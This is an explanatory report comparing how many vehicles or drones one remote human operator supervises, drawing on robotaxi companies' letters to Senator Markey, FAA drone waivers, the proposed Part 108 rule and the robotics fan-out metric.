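Zoox can adjust the ratio during the day by reducing the number of cars. In an invented example, ten tacticians cover 200 cars, and each car needs help 3% of the time, so on average six tacticians are busy. Then fog arrives and the cars need help 6% of the time. Answering every request at once would now take twelve tacticians on average, so with only ten, a queue forms and keeps growing. If Zoox withdraws 100 cars, the average falls back to six, and the ratio drops from 20 vehicles per tactician to ten without any hiring.

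A company can stop offering rides within seconds, but cars already carrying passengers must finish their trips and may still need remote help along the way. Limiting rides therefore works better for a problem that builds up over an hour than for one that stops a hundred cars in a minute, such as a city-wide power cut. The company must also be willing to turn away paying customers. Zoox did not tell Markey what level of utilization triggers a reduction, or how often it has made one.

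Zoox's letter and the press reports cited here don't give a ratio or a number of tacticians, but Zoox's mileage suggests that it can't have matched Waymo's ratio. Axios reported that Zoox's cars covered just over 3 million miles in the roughly 11 months before August 2026. Spread over a whole year, that would be about 340 miles an hour for the entire fleet, which is what a single Waymo agent covers on average. Zoox needs several tacticians on duty however few miles its cars drive, if only to staff more than one centre and allow for breaks. Its small fleet must therefore have given it far fewer miles per operator than Waymo, regardless of the quality of its software.

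Zoox includes its remote staff when it assesses safety. A company executive told Axios (*How Zoox decided its robotaxi was safe*, 2026) that Zoox adds up the risk from hardware, software and operations, then compares the total with data on human drivers. In principle, this total could show how safety changes as each tactician takes on more cars, which a ratio alone can't show. But The Next Web (2026) pointed out that Zoox has not published its fleet's current figure, so outsiders can't tell how much of the total depends on staffing.

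### Tesla's queue and its remote driving

Tesla has run a robotaxi service in Austin, Texas, since June 2025. A remote operator joins a trip when a passenger asks for help or the car sends a request for help. Passengers get a two-way audio connection. Requests from cars go into a queue, and software assigns them to operators.

According to Tesla's letter to Markey, operators who connect to a car may give advice or change the car's path. They may also send a few commands, which can move the car a short distance forwards or backwards at low speed, lock or unlock the doors, restart a system, or change the destination. An operator may take direct control only when all of this has failed.

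A Tesla operator can take over driving remotely only when the car is moving at no more than 2 mph (or is standing still, according to another passage of the letter). The automated driving system must also grant access, and the software checks the connection quality and the vehicle's health before it accepts a command. The operator can then drive at up to 10 mph. Tesla allows this because an operator can promptly move a car that has stopped in a bad place, whereas a field employee or firefighter would first have to get there.

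Tesla's reason for allowing remote driving makes sense for blocked traffic, and Waymo built its 2 mph tool for a similar problem. But Tesla gives its remote operators much more authority, and Markey's office argued that this makes the company's refusal to say how often they intervene especially worrying. Tesla described remote driving as rare but gave no number.

Remote driving probably has only a small effect on how many cars one operator can cover. At 10 mph a car travels a quarter of a mile in 90 seconds, so even with time to study the scene, a typical rescue should keep the operator from other requests for only a few minutes. The effect would be larger if several cars got stuck at once, because each would need its own remote driver.

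Tesla named two centres, in Austin and in Palo Alto, California, but did not say how many people work in either. It says the Palo Alto staff provide an added layer of redundancy for the Austin service. They may spend their shifts answering requests or mostly stand by in case the Austin staff can't, so anyone calculating Tesla's ratio would have to decide whether to count them.

Tesla says its operators only answer requests, which would make their job similar to that of Waymo's agents. It did not say whether other employees watch the cars on live video, ride in them or drive behind them. In its letter, Tesla says that software checks operators for inattention and promises to remove anyone found in "drowsy or fatigued driving". That phrase fits a more active job than waiting for requests, though Tesla may have just borrowed it from its rules for drivers. The letter is weak evidence either way,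 since it is the company's own account and has not been independently checked.

### The companies compared

The table uses the companies' own descriptions, from February and March 2026 for the seven that Markey questioned and from November 2023 for Cruise.

| Company | What it disclosed about remote staffing | Vehicles per operator | What it left undisclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise | A session every four to five miles | 15 to 20 | Total agents; staffing by hour; share of sessions with human input |
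| Waymo | About 70 agents on duty; half in the US, half in the Philippines | About 43, calculated from the whole fleet | Ratio for cars in service, by city and hour; request rate; size of the Event Response Team |
| Zoox | Several US centres; fewer cars offered when tacticians are busy | Not given | Number of tacticians; request rate; the utilization that triggers a cut |
| Tesla | Centres in Austin and Palo Alto; remote driving at up to 10 mph | Not given | Number of operators; request rate; how often they drive |
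| Aurora | Centres in Texas and Pennsylvania, open day and night | Not given | Number of specialists; request rate |
| May Mobility | A "relatively small" team in Michigan | Not given | Number of agents; request rate |
| Motional | One centre in Las Vegas; types of help needed | Not given | Number of agents; request rate |
| Nuro | US centres only | Not given | Number and location of staff; request rate |

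Even if every company disclosed its figures, not every row would be comparable. Aurora's trucks spend hours on freeways, where they might contact a specialist much less often than a taxi that stops at a crowded kerb every few minutes. Markey's office noted that Motional's vehicles typically operate with a supervisor on board. That person can deal with many problems on the spot, so Motional could report a very high number of vehicles per remote agent without having shown that its cars can operate with nobody on board.

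## How many drones may one pilot fly in the United States today?

By default, a pilot may fly only one drone at a time. A company that wants each pilot to fly several needs the FAA's permission, and the FAA posts many of these approvals online, whereas robotaxi companies mostly keep their ratios private. Certificates from 2025 allow up to 10 drones per pilot at Zipline and 100 at Wing, both delivery companies, and 30 at Percepto, which inspects infrastructure. None of the three certificates allows a company to carry customers' goods for payment beyond the pilot's sight, so these maximums do not apply to ordinary drone delivery.

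### The default and the two ways around it

Part 107 sets the US rules for drones weighing less than 55 pounds. Section 107.35, as it stood in June 2026 in eCFR's *Part 107—Small Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, forbids anyone to fly more than one drone at a time. The limit also covers the pilot in command, who is responsible for the flight even when somebody else has the controls, and the visual observer, who watches the drone and the sky around it. According to FAA guidance quoted by Rupprecht Law, a law firm, the limit applies to automated flights too, so a pilot who only supervises two drones that fly themselves still needs permission.

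Section 107.205 allows the FAA to waive this limit. An applicant must describe the whole operation and show that it can be done safely. The regulation includes no test of how many drones a pilot can handle and no formula for calculating a new limit from the evidence. The FAA can add any conditions it considers necessary and can cancel the waiver if the applicant breaks one.

The FAA has started using AI to process these applications faster, according to its *Drone Normalization Strategy Report* (2026), and planned to issue a rule in 2026 that would replace much of this case-by-case approval. Some companies would rather keep their waivers. Zoldi's *The Delta Between Approved BVLOS Operations and FAA NPRM* reports complaints that parts of the proposed rule would allow fewer drones per supervisor.

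A waiver of section 107.35 is of limited use to a delivery company. Flying beyond the pilot's sight requires a separate waiver of section 107.31, which the FAA cannot grant for carrying other people's property for payment. FAA's *Package Delivery by Drone (Part 135)* describes an air carrier certificate under Part 135 as the only way for small drones to make such deliveries. Part 107 does not cover air carriers, so section 107.35 does not apply to them, and any limit on drones per pilot must come from the FAA's approval of the individual company.

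That approval takes much more work than a waiver. Many air carrier rules, such as the requirement to carry flight manuals in the aircraft, are written for aircraft with a crew on board, so the company petitions for exemptions from them. UPS Flight Forward, UPS's drone airline, already had relief from 26 sections of the rules when it asked for more, according to the FAA's *Exemption No. 18339D* (2023). The FAA invited public comments on the petition, and UPS had to argue that granting it was in the public interest. Before issuing an air carrier certificate, the FAA also inspects a company's facilities, tests its pilots and checks its flight and maintenance procedures.

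### Waivers for 10, 30 and 100 drones

In April 2019, Wing, a sister company of Waymo, became the first drone delivery company to get a Part 135 certificate. It could fly only one drone at a time, according to *UAS Drone Delivery Gets Off the Ground*. The FAA's *Certificate of Waiver or Authorization* (2023) let each Wing pilot fly up to 50 drones under Part 107, but only in daylight, over sparsely populated land or places with restricted access, and with at least one observer.

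The FAA's *Certificate of Waiver* (2025) for Wing replaced that approval and doubled the maximum to 100. The waiver runs from 2 September 2025 to 30 September 2029 and covers flights beyond the pilot's sight and, with restrictions, over people and moving vehicles. The pilot may be anywhere in the continental United States, but Wing must still post observers near the drones. A separate document lists the sites, including some for testing and demonstrations.

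Zipline's approval is narrower, and its conditions suit a test programme much better than a delivery service. The FAA's *Certificate of Waiver* (2025), in force from 19 November 2025 to 2 July 2027, allows Zipline 10 drones per pilot at two sites called Nest 0 and Nest Z. The pilot must be inside the operating area with at least one observer, and only people directly involved may have access while several drones are flying. If another aircraft enters the area or the satellite positioning signal degrades, Zipline must stop flying as soon as it safely can.

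Percepto (2023) announced in November 2023 that the FAA had approved 30 drones per pilot, up from one. The company's current FAA *Certificate of Waiver* (2025) also allows 30 drones per pilot and runs from 12 May 2025 to 31 December 2028. Percepto's drones fly from docking stations at mapped sites and must stay within 200 feet of the ground. The waiver doesn't specifically require observers, but the crew must match the one in Percepto's application. Flying low helps prevent collisions with crewed aircraft, which seldom fly below 200 feet away from airports. Crop-dusters and helicopters sometimes do, so Percepto must give a copy of the waiver to their operators if they routinely use the local area.

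Some limits are lower. Sunflower Labs, which makes security drones, says the FAA lets it fly up to six per pilot, according to Design & Development Today's *Startup Granted FAA Waiver Allowing One Pilot to Fly Up to Six*. The manufacturer Hylio asked to fly three of its AG-230 farm drones per pilot at night, within sight and without observers. The AG-230 weighs more than 55 pounds, so Hylio needed an exemption rather than a Part 107 waiver, according to its petition as described by FAA (2024). The FAA granted the exemption in March 2024, according to *UAS “Advanced Operations” Exemptions* (2024) by NAAA, the trade association for crop-spraying pilots.

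| Company | Approved maximum | Dates | Aircraft and place | Required staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wing | 100 per pilot | 2 Sept 2025 to 30 Sept 2029 | Model named in the application; listed test, demonstration and operational sites | Pilot in the continental US; enough observers to watch two miles around a drone |
| Percepto | 30 per pilot | 12 May 2025 to 31 Dec 2028 | Docked inspection drones; mapped sites | Pilot in the continental US; other crew as in the application |
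| Zipline | 10 per pilot | 19 Nov 2025 to 2 July 2027 | Model named in the application, under 55 pounds; Nest 0 and Nest Z | Pilot on site; at least one observer |
| Hylio | 3 per pilot | Granted March 2024 | AG-230 farm drones, over 55 pounds; within the pilot's sight | No observer |

These maximums count only pilots. Zipline's ten drones need at least two people, the pilot and an observer, so the company can fly at most five drones per person on duty. Wing can also fly at most half as many drones per person as per pilot. None of Percepto's 27 special conditions requires the company to tell the FAA how many drones a pilot actually flies at once.

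Wing, Percepto and Zipline have almost identical conditions setting the maximum. One pilot may operate up to a certain number of drones of a named model through a combined control system, with redundant flight controls and radio links. Only the number differs, except that Zipline has an extra condition about restricted access. The certificates give no reason for choosing 10, 30 or 100, and these limits are not a reliable measure of whose software or pilots are best, since Zipline, for example, may simply have asked for 10.

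It is also unclear from the wording whether a drone waiting on its pad between flights counts toward the limit, which in Wing's case is "operations of up to 100" drones. If it does, the pilot will usually have fewer than 100 in the air.

### Paid deliveries

The ratio for paid deliveries is harder to establish, but UPS's case gives the most detail. In March 2023 UPS asked the FAA to let its pilots fly Matternet M2 quadcopters in North Carolina, Florida and Ohio from a control centre in Kentucky instead of from the launch sites. The FAA agreed that September. According to the summary of UPS's petition in the FAA's decision, the company proposed to start with one drone per pilot.

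The move changed how many people each flight needed, though each pilot still flew only one drone. A typical route had three people, a pilot and two observers. With the pilot in Kentucky, it would need four, because a third observer would have to take the pilot's place on site. UPS also planned to use a ground radar to watch for other aircraft, first near The Villages in Florida. Two ground crew could then replace the three observers, bringing the total back to three. The ground crew would inspect and load the drone but not scan the sky.

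The trade publication Practical Ecommerce gave a higher number, reporting that UPS would use its control centre to fly up to three drones per operator. Both accounts can be true if UPS meant to start with one and add more later. But the report of three describes a plan, so it is not good evidence of the FAA's maximum or of how many drones UPS's pilots have flown at once.

UPS's system helps explain why three might be manageable. The drones fly programmed routes that the crew can't alter. When the radar detects an aircraft that may come near, the pilot's screen shows it in yellow and a voice calls "caution". If the aircraft is likely to come within UPS's limits of 250 feet vertically and 2,000 feet horizontally, it turns red on the screen and the pilot must act. The pilot can make the drone hold, reverse, resume its route or land in an emergency. With so few choices, a pilot could probably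 look after several drones in quiet airspace, but would have to deal with two red warnings in quick succession if two drones met traffic at once.

The Air Line Pilots Association, a union, objected that the public could not judge the plan because UPS had submitted its radar test results confidentially. The FAA replied that it had reviewed the confidential material and would check the radar in operation before UPS relied on it. That may be a sound way to approve a system, but outsiders still cannot test the evidence behind UPS's staffing.

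The FAA collects more information from UPS than from Percepto. UPS must report any intervention, incident or accident within 24 hours, and supply data on how well its collision-avoidance system works. Percepto's waiver has no equivalent condition, so the general Part 107 rule applies, which gives pilots ten days to report serious injuries and property damage above $500. Percepto would not have to report a near miss caused by an overloaded pilot unless it led to such an injury or damage.

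The FAA also gave Zipline permission in September 2023 to make paid deliveries beyond visual line of sight, as DroneDJ's *Zipline earns FAA BVLOS exemption crucial to unlocking full drone-delivery potential* (2023) reported. The exemption covers the areas around Salt Lake City, Utah, and Bentonville, Arkansas, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *FAA Authorizes Zipline for BVLOS Flights*. It has 95 conditions, according to FreightWaves' *Zipline secures key operational approval for drone package deliveries*. For example, Zipline's Sparrow drones must stay below 400 feet, and the company must submit a plan for avoiding collisions at every location. Zipline cannot combine this exemption with its separate ten-drone waiver unless the FAA specifically agrees.

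Amazon's drone delivery company, Prime Air, started commercial flights in Pendleton, Oregon, in August 2020. It was the first company to use a drone heavier than 55 pounds under Part 135. A Part 107 waiver could not have covered a drone that heavy. The FAA's overview gives no maximum number of drones per pilot for Amazon or for any of the seven delivery companies the FAA had approved by April 2025.

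Each delivery company may still have a limit, which could be in the conditions of its exemption or in its operations specifications, where the FAA sets out what a particular air carrier may do. UPS told the FAA that changing its mix of pilots and observers would mean amending its pilots' letters of authorization, so at least some of its staffing rules were outside the exemption. Finding a company's approved ratio may therefore mean checking several documents, and the ratio can't be inferred from Wing's figure of 100.

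### Wing's waiver, condition by condition

Wing's 100-drone approval still helps show what a pilot limit does, because its conditions cover most of the ways a drone can hurt someone. The limit itself caps how many drones can need one pilot's attention at once, and how many that pilot's mistake can affect. The pilot must keep all of them inside the operating area and stop the flights if people or other aircraft are in danger. The control station must show each drone's position, height, speed, battery and signal strength, and alert the pilot when something goes wrong. But the condition that sets the limit doesn't give a maximum time for responding to an alert.

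The observers are the main protection against collisions with other aircraft. Wing must have enough of them to watch at least two miles of airspace around each drone, and they must be able to reach the pilot immediately. A light aircraft flying at 120 mph covers two miles in a minute, so a pilot who is told about it at that distance has at most a minute to move the drones in its way. If all 100 drones needed separate commands, the pilot would have 0.6 seconds for each. Usually only a few will be in danger, and the control system may be able to move several together. Still, a pilot with more drones needs earlier warning, so the pilot limit and the detection rules depend on each other.

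Wing must also monitor a receiver for ADS-B, a system many aircraft use to broadcast their position. The receiver can't detect aircraft that lack a working transmitter. Wing's own drones aren't allowed to transmit, so an aircraft's crew can't use ADS-B to see them, and Wing must keep them out of the aircraft's way.

Route limits do more to protect people on the ground. The drones follow programmed routes inside a geofence, a software boundary they should not cross, and normally stay below 400 feet. Wing must design the routes to avoid people and traffic. A drone may pass over somebody briefly, but may not hover there or fly over a crowd. Before the first flight, the pilot surveys the site for obstacles and checks that the radio signal is strong enough along the whole route. These conditions work the same way whether the pilot has one drone or 100, unless the pilot must depart from the plan.

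The weather limits depend on the site. At Wing's operational and demonstration sites, the drones must stay out of cloud, and visibility must be at least half a mile; the ordinary rule requires three miles. At test sites, they may fly in cloud and in zero visibility as long as they stay inside the site.

These limits seem hard to reconcile with the observer condition. An observer who can see half a mile covers only a sixteenth of the area within two miles of a drone. Wing would need more than 16 observers to watch all of it, because their circles of view would have to overlap. In zero visibility, no number of observers could watch it by eye. Few light aircraft fly in such weather, which reduces the risk, but observers also offer the least protection then. Wing's application may resolve this, because many of the conditions refer to it for details.

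Automatic landing protects people when the pilot can't control a drone. If a drone loses its link, it first flies a set route to regain contact, then follows the procedure in Wing's application. Each drone also has an independent flight termination system that must bring it down safely inside the area if the control system fails. Wing must check that system before every flight and must also ensure that one drone's failure does not affect the others.

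These systems respond to technical faults, however, not to a busy pilot. If the observer reports an approaching helicopter while the pilot is dealing with three other drones, the automatic systems may treat the flight as normal because the drone has a good link and a full battery. The pilot limit is supposed to cover such cases, but 100 is a high limit unless these calls are very rare or the pilot can act on many drones at once.

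Most of the waiver's safety comes from conditions other than the ratio. If the FAA halved the limit to 50 and changed nothing else, the pilot would have twice as much time for each drone, but the routes, weather limits and automatic landings would protect people as before. A company that copied Wing's ratio without the observers and route limits would not have the same protection.

### Why light shows can use hundreds

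In a drone light show, one pilot may launch hundreds of aircraft as a swarm, a group of drones that software coordinates. Tempest Droneworx, a company that has worked on drone traffic control, describes swarms as a common way to fly several drones at once. Light shows usually take place within the pilot's sight, so organisers need a waiver of section 107.35 but not of the line-of-sight rule.

The number is acceptable because of the precautions taken at a drone show. The crew clears the ground under the formation and keeps spectators far enough away that a falling drone should not reach them. The organiser picks a time and place where there should be no other aircraft, and has people watch the sky. Before take-off, software calculates every drone's path second by second, keeping the drones apart. If something goes wrong, the pilot can stop the show by commanding every drone to hold, return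 or land.

The pilot therefore watches one formation and mainly has to decide whether to continue. Going from 100 drones to 500 adds work before the show, when the crew has to place and check them, but hardly changes that decision. A hundred delivery drones, by contrast, make separate flights, each with its own route, customer and weather. Stopping them all at once would leave them over streets and gardens across a city, and each would need somewhere to land.

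All the drones in a show depend on the same software and flight plan, so one wrong file could send hundreds of them off course together. The stop command may not help if they have already collided. In that case the empty ground protects the audience, and the organiser has to make that area larger if the drones fly higher or faster.

The operation allowed by Wing's 2023 waiver had a lot in common with a drone light show. Its 50 drones flew planned routes over restricted or sparsely populated land, each aircraft had a "land now" command, and Wing had to keep the routes apart so that one fault would not spread. Those conditions are much harder to meet when delivering to customers, because the drones have to fly to where people live.

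## What would the FAA's proposed rule for long-distance drone flights change?

In August 2025 the FAA proposed Part 108, a rule that would let companies routinely fly drones beyond the pilot's sight without a special waiver or exemption. The company, rather than a licensed pilot, would be responsible for its flights, and one employee could watch several drones. Companies using the simpler of two kinds of approval would usually face a limit on fleet size, which for delivery would be 100 drones. The rule would not set a single national limit on drones per person, and published summaries differ on who would set the number.

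The rule was not yet final on 3 December 2026. It had been under review at the White House's Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs since 10 July, according to AVweb's *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (2026). The final text may differ from the proposal described here.

The FAA Reauthorization Act of 2024 gave the agency four months to publish a proposal and another 16 to finish the rule. The FAA published its proposal on 7 August 2025, almost 11 months late, which moved the deadline for the final rule to 7 December 2026. An executive order of June 2025 had set an earlier deadline, giving the FAA 240 days to publish a final rule, according to Pillsbury's *FAA Proposed Rule BVLOS* (2025). That period ended around the end of January 2026, but that month the FAA instead reopened public comments on one disputed part of the proposal, the right of way between drones and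 crewed aircraft.

### From a pilot to a company

Under Part 107, the remote pilot in command is responsible for the flight and has final authority over it, according to eCFR's *§ 107.19 Remote pilot in command*. Part 108 would give almost the same authority over a whole fleet to a manager called the operations supervisor. Pilot Institute's *Part 108 Explained*, a guide from a drone training school, quotes the FAA as calling this person "the final authority as to the safe and secure operation" of all the drones, which closely follows Part 107's wording.

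The FAA's reason is that drones increasingly fly themselves. In the preamble explaining its proposal, it wrote that "the role of the pilot has and will continue to decrease". DroneXL's *New FAA Drone Rules Part 108 Explained* (2025) quotes a longer passage, in which the FAA says the industry relies on technology more than on human intervention for safe flight, partly because nobody on board can take control.

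A flight coordinator would watch the drones day to day, a role Pilot Institute describes as "tactical oversight." Inside Unmanned Systems' *New BVLOS Rule Proposes Comprehensive Pathway for Routine Operations* noted that neither the coordinator nor the supervisor would need an FAA pilot certificate. Coordinators would need five hours of supervised experience with the model they fly, and another five hours every 12 months. Few people would encounter a serious emergency in five hours, let alone two at once, so a coordinator's readiness for emergencies would depend largely on the company's training.

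Coordinators would also have fewer controls than a pilot. Pilot Institute describes "simplified user interaction", in which software keeps the drone stable in normal and abnormal conditions and limits what a person can change. Having fewer choices makes it easier to look after several drones, as UPS's short list of commands does for its pilots, but it also gives the coordinator fewer ways to respond if the software is wrong.

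Moving responsibility from the pilot to the company could make high ratios safer or more dangerous. A company that gives each coordinator 30 drones would be responsible for the result, whereas under Part 107 the pilot is responsible for all 30, even if an employer insisted on that number. But a pilot has the final say over the flight and a certificate to lose, so they have good reason to refuse an excessive workload. A coordinator would have neither, and the supervisor, who would have the final say, may not be watching the drones. The change therefore helps only if the FAA is willing to penalise companies that overload their staff. A contributor with a background in traditional aviation wrote in Commercial UAV News' *The Notice of Proposed Rulemaking for Part 108 Is Finally Here* that replacing the pilot in command was the proposal's most important implication.

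Summaries sometimes confuse the supervisor's job with the coordinator's. DroneXL describes a supervisor who makes sure the automation is working, but Pilot Institute says the supervisor does not deal directly with the aircraft. So a claim that "one supervisor" could run a fleet of 500 drones may mean only that one manager is accountable for them, while 25 coordinators monitor them.

### Who would set the number of drones per coordinator?

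Under the proposed rule, one coordinator could watch several drones, according to Pilot Institute. *The BVLOS Rulemaking* (Nilsson, 2025) also describes a section on flying several aircraft at once. The accounts differ on who would decide how many drones one coordinator could watch.

Nilsson, an aviation lawyer, says section 108.210(b) would bar a coordinator from managing more drones than they can safely handle, in normal conditions and in emergencies, as judged by FAA-approved standards. Pilot Institute instead cites section 108.720, which would require the manufacturer's manual to give the ratio of drones to coordinators.

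The two accounts may describe different steps of one process. Before a drone model can fly under Part 108, its manufacturer must use an FAA-approved method to show that the design meets the agency's requirements. If that method covers the coordinator's workload, it could be the approved standard Nilsson mentions. The manufacturer would then calculate the maximum number of drones per coordinator and print it in the manual. The company operating the drones would have to stay within that limit, and set a lower one where the work is harder. The FAA could review the staffing again when the company applied for permission to operate.

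On this reading, the manufacturer proposes the maximum ratio, the FAA approves the calculation method, and the company is responsible for each day's staffing. If the FAA instead had to approve a separate number for every company, it would still be setting ratios much as it does under today's waivers.

The choice of who sets the ratio would affect safety and what the public can learn. A manufacturer knows its control station best, but a higher ratio makes its drones cheaper to run and easier to sell. Its ratio would also be the same over empty farmland and near a busy heliport, unless its manual distinguished between them. An operating company knows its routes and weather, but it saves on wages by raising the ratio. The FAA has no financial interest in a higher ratio, though it would need time to examine each case, and the proposal is meant to reduce that work. The public can read many of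 the FAA's waivers online, but a manufacturer might give its manual only to customers, so the public could know less about approved ratios than it does now.

Whoever sets the number will need to define "safely handle". Suppose a standard required a coordinator to start dealing with every alert within 30 seconds, and each alert took 20 seconds to resolve. If three drones raised alerts together, the coordinator would reach the second after 20 seconds but the third only after 40, which would miss the limit. A manufacturer could then test how often three alerts coincide when 10, 20 or 50 drones are in the air. Without a time limit, two manufacturers with equally good systems could state very different ratios.

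The proposal also limits working hours. According to Pilot Institute, staff could work up to 14 hours a day and 50 hours a week, with ten hours of continuous rest in every 24 and one day off a week. A company flying day and night would therefore need at least four people to fill each coordinator's position, as Aurora does for its remote specialists. The accounts of the proposal don't mention a lower ratio for the end of a long shift, so a coordinator could supervise the same number of drones for all 14 hours.

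### Would every flight need a coordinator?

Sources also disagree on whether a company must have both a supervisor and flight coordinators. The FAA's *Fact Sheet BVLOS* says, under a heading about certified operators, that the agency proposes to require both positions. Inside Unmanned Systems likewise reported that each certificate holder must fill both. *Landmark Proposed Rule May Open American Skies to Expanded Commercial Drone Deployments*, by the law firm Crowell & Moring, says a company must have a supervisor but flight coordinators only "as needed".

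Industry experts interviewed by Zoldi found the proposal inconsistent on this point. They read it as letting one supervisor oversee a fleet of highly automated drones in some circumstances, such as when the system had passed a particular validation check or the company had designated a coordinator. A company might then have to employ coordinators without assigning one to every flight. Pilot Institute says a recreational flyer would need no supervisor, but the drone would have to stay within 10 nautical miles of its flight coordinator.

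If some flights have no coordinator, the ratio will be harder to interpret. If a company has 100 drones in the air and three coordinators on duty, who watch 60 of them, it could report 20 drones per coordinator, counting only the flights they watch, or 33, counting the whole fleet. A reader couldn't tell from either figure that 40 drones had no coordinator.

### Limits on the fleet

The proposal's most quoted numbers, 100 drones for deliveries and 25 for surveys, are limits on fleet size. They apply to permits, the simpler form of approval, which the FAA says it could issue promptly. Each permit would last 24 months and cover one type of flying. The table is based on Pilot Institute's list.

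| Permit | Maximum active drones | Maximum weight (pounds) | Highest population category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Package delivery | 100 | 55 | 3 |
| Demonstration | 50 | 110 | 2 |
| Aerial survey | 25 | 110 | 3 |
| Civic interest, such as wildfire work | 25 | 110 | 3 |
| Agriculture | 10 | 1,320 | 1 |
| Training | 10 | 1,320 | 1 |
| Recreation | 1 | 55 | 3 |
| Flight test | No limit | 1,320 | 1 |

The proposed rule has five population categories. Category 1 covers flights more than a mile from any group of ten people. Category 3 covers flights within a mile of a group of 25, Category 4 starts within half a mile of a group of 100, and Category 5 covers flights within half a mile of a group of 2,500. Nilsson says the FAA would use LandScan USA, a national population dataset, to estimate how many people live or work beneath a route.

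A delivery company with 100 active drones would comply with the fleet limit whether it had one coordinator for all of them or ten coordinators with ten each. If the drone's manual allowed 20 per coordinator, the company would need five coordinators on duty, and a company with 1,000 of the same drones would need 50. The fleet limit keeps the first company small, which limits how much harm its mistakes can do, but each coordinator's workload would be the same at both companies.

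A low limit on fleet size can still reduce the number of drones per pilot. Percepto's current waiver allows 30 inspection drones per pilot, but inspection would fall under the aerial survey permit, which would limit a company to 25 active drones in total. However good its software, Percepto would need a certificate to keep its present ratio. This may be one reason some companies would prefer to keep their waivers.

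Nilsson expects companies to move to Part 108 as their waivers and exemptions expire, and says existing approvals would remain valid only for a transition period set by the FAA. Pilot Institute says pilots could no longer apply for new waivers to fly drones beyond their sight under Part 107.

As with Wing's waiver, it is unclear whether drones waiting between flights count towards the limit. If "active" means in the air, a delivery company could own 200 drones and rotate them. If it means in service, the company could use only 100, plus spares, and would usually have far fewer in flight.

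### What a certificate adds

A company that wanted a larger fleet, heavier drones or flights over more people would need an operating certificate. Pilot Institute says a certificate would often remove the limit on the number of aircraft and, for deliveries, would raise the maximum weight from 55 to 110 pounds. Flights in Categories 4 and 5 would also require one. Category 4 includes flights within half a mile of a group of 100 people, such as the residents of a large apartment building, so many companies delivering in towns would probably need a certificate even with only a few drones.

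In return, the FAA would examine the operation thoroughly before approving it and monitor the company more closely afterwards. The company would have to assess its communications and the risk to people on the ground, and run a formal training programme. It would also need a safety management system, which is a documented routine for finding hazards, reducing them and checking that the measures work.

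The safety management system could do more to control workload than the fleet limits. If a company's records showed that coordinators answered alerts late whenever they had more than 15 drones, managers would be expected to recognise the hazard and act on it, even if the manual allowed 20. The system's effect depends largely on whether the company measures response times and whether FAA inspectors ask to see them.

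A certificate would replace a fixed limit on the fleet with closer supervision of the company. This is reasonable, since a well-run company with 500 drones may be safer than a careless one with 50. But safety would depend most on the quality of the FAA's inspections in the operations with the most drones, over the most people.

Pilot Institute also says companies would have to send the FAA aggregate flight data every month and report certain safety events within ten days. Its list of required reports doesn't include how many drones each coordinator watched. Manufacturers would have to keep flight data for at least two years and give it to the FAA on request. An inspector could compare those records with a company's rosters to work out the ratio for any hour, though the result would be less certain if coordinators weren't assigned specific drones.

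### What the public comments disputed

The official record lists 1,025,014 comments on the proposal (FAA, 2025), while *Part 108*, an article in a helicopter industry magazine, gives nearly 3,100 (Huber, 2025). The larger number may include many copies of the same letters. The FAA said duplicates would carry no extra weight, according to AVweb's *FAA Reopens Part 108 Comment Period on BVLOS Rule*.

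Few of the public arguments were about the number of drones per person. The FAA said more than half of the first-round comments concerned right of way. Today drones must give way to all crewed aircraft. Under the proposal, crewed aircraft that weren't broadcasting their position electronically would generally have to give way to Part 108 drones. There would be exceptions near airports, in the busiest controlled airspace and over the most crowded places. A pilot spraying crops in an aircraft without a transmitter might therefore have to avoid a delivery drone.

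The Air Line Pilots Association, the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association (AOPA) and other groups feared that this would increase the risk to crewed aircraft, according to FLYING's *Pilots Concern Part 108 Drone Proposal*. AOPA (2025) argued in its comments that the FAA still misunderstood how many aircraft fly at low altitude. AOPA, crop-spraying pilots, aerial firefighters and helicopter operators agreed on a joint preamble for their separate comments. They accepted that long-distance drone flights need to grow, but said this should not come at the expense of existing users of the airspace.

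In *Unlocking Routine BVLOS Operations*, AUVSI, the drone industry's trade association, called the proposal one of the most consequential in the history of commercial drones in the United States. It argued that the existing patchwork of waivers had allowed new uses but kept them small in scale.

The dispute over right of way affects staffing, although neither side framed it that way, because coordinators can watch many drones only if they don't have to search the sky around each one. The proposed rule would relieve them of much of that work by requiring software to detect aircraft that broadcast their position and by making the pilots of most other aircraft responsible for avoiding the drones. But a small drone is hard to see from a moving cockpit. If a pilot whose aircraft isn't broadcasting fails to see the drone, the coordinator may not know that a collision is about to happen.

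If the FAA agrees with the pilots and keeps the current right-of-way priority, companies will need a way to detect aircraft that don't broadcast their position everywhere they fly. Sensors that steer the drone away automatically would add little to a coordinator's workload. Human observers would add more, because somebody has to receive each warning and act on it, and the company would also have to pay them. The final right-of-way rule could therefore change how many drones one person can practically oversee, even if the section on coordinators stays the same.

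In January 2026, participants in FAA listening sessions suggested a compromise in which aircraft without installed equipment would use portable transmitters. The FAA then asked for comments on whether such devices were available and what standards they should meet. Agencies normally answer the main objections in the preamble to the final rule, so as of 3 December the FAA had yet to give its full reply, including any response on the number of drones per coordinator.

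## How many machines can one person supervise?

A short calculation from robotics gives a starting point for setting the maximum number of machines per operator. It uses how long a machine can run alone and how long a person takes to help it. Cruise's figures give a ceiling of 25 to 50 cars per agent. The practical limit is lower because requests arrive at random and people lose track of things. It also depends a great deal on whether agents work separately or as a pool.

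### Fan-out

The calculation comes from *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, by Olsen and Goodrich, two computer scientists at Brigham Young University. They imagine a simple robot crossing a field of trees and rocks. The user points it in a direction and can then do something else until it meets an obstacle, where it stops and waits. Neglect time is how long the user can ignore the robot before its performance drops below an acceptable level. Interaction time is roughly how long the user then needs to get it going again.

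A robot's working life is therefore a repeated cycle of neglect time followed by interaction time, and it needs the user only in the second part. If that part is a tenth of the cycle, a user who never rests can keep ten robots going. Olsen and Goodrich call this number the fan-out:

fan-out = (neglect time + interaction time) ÷ interaction time = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

The "plus one" is the robot the user is helping. A robot that runs for nine minutes and then needs one minute of help has a fan-out of ten, because nine others can run while the user helps it.

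Kyle Vogt said that Cruise's cars received remote assistance 2–4% of the time. If each session occupied one agent throughout, the maximum number of cars per agent, or fan-out, is one divided by that share, which gives 25 at 4% and 50 at 2%. Cruise had 15 to 20 cars per agent, which was below the maximum but perhaps not far below it.

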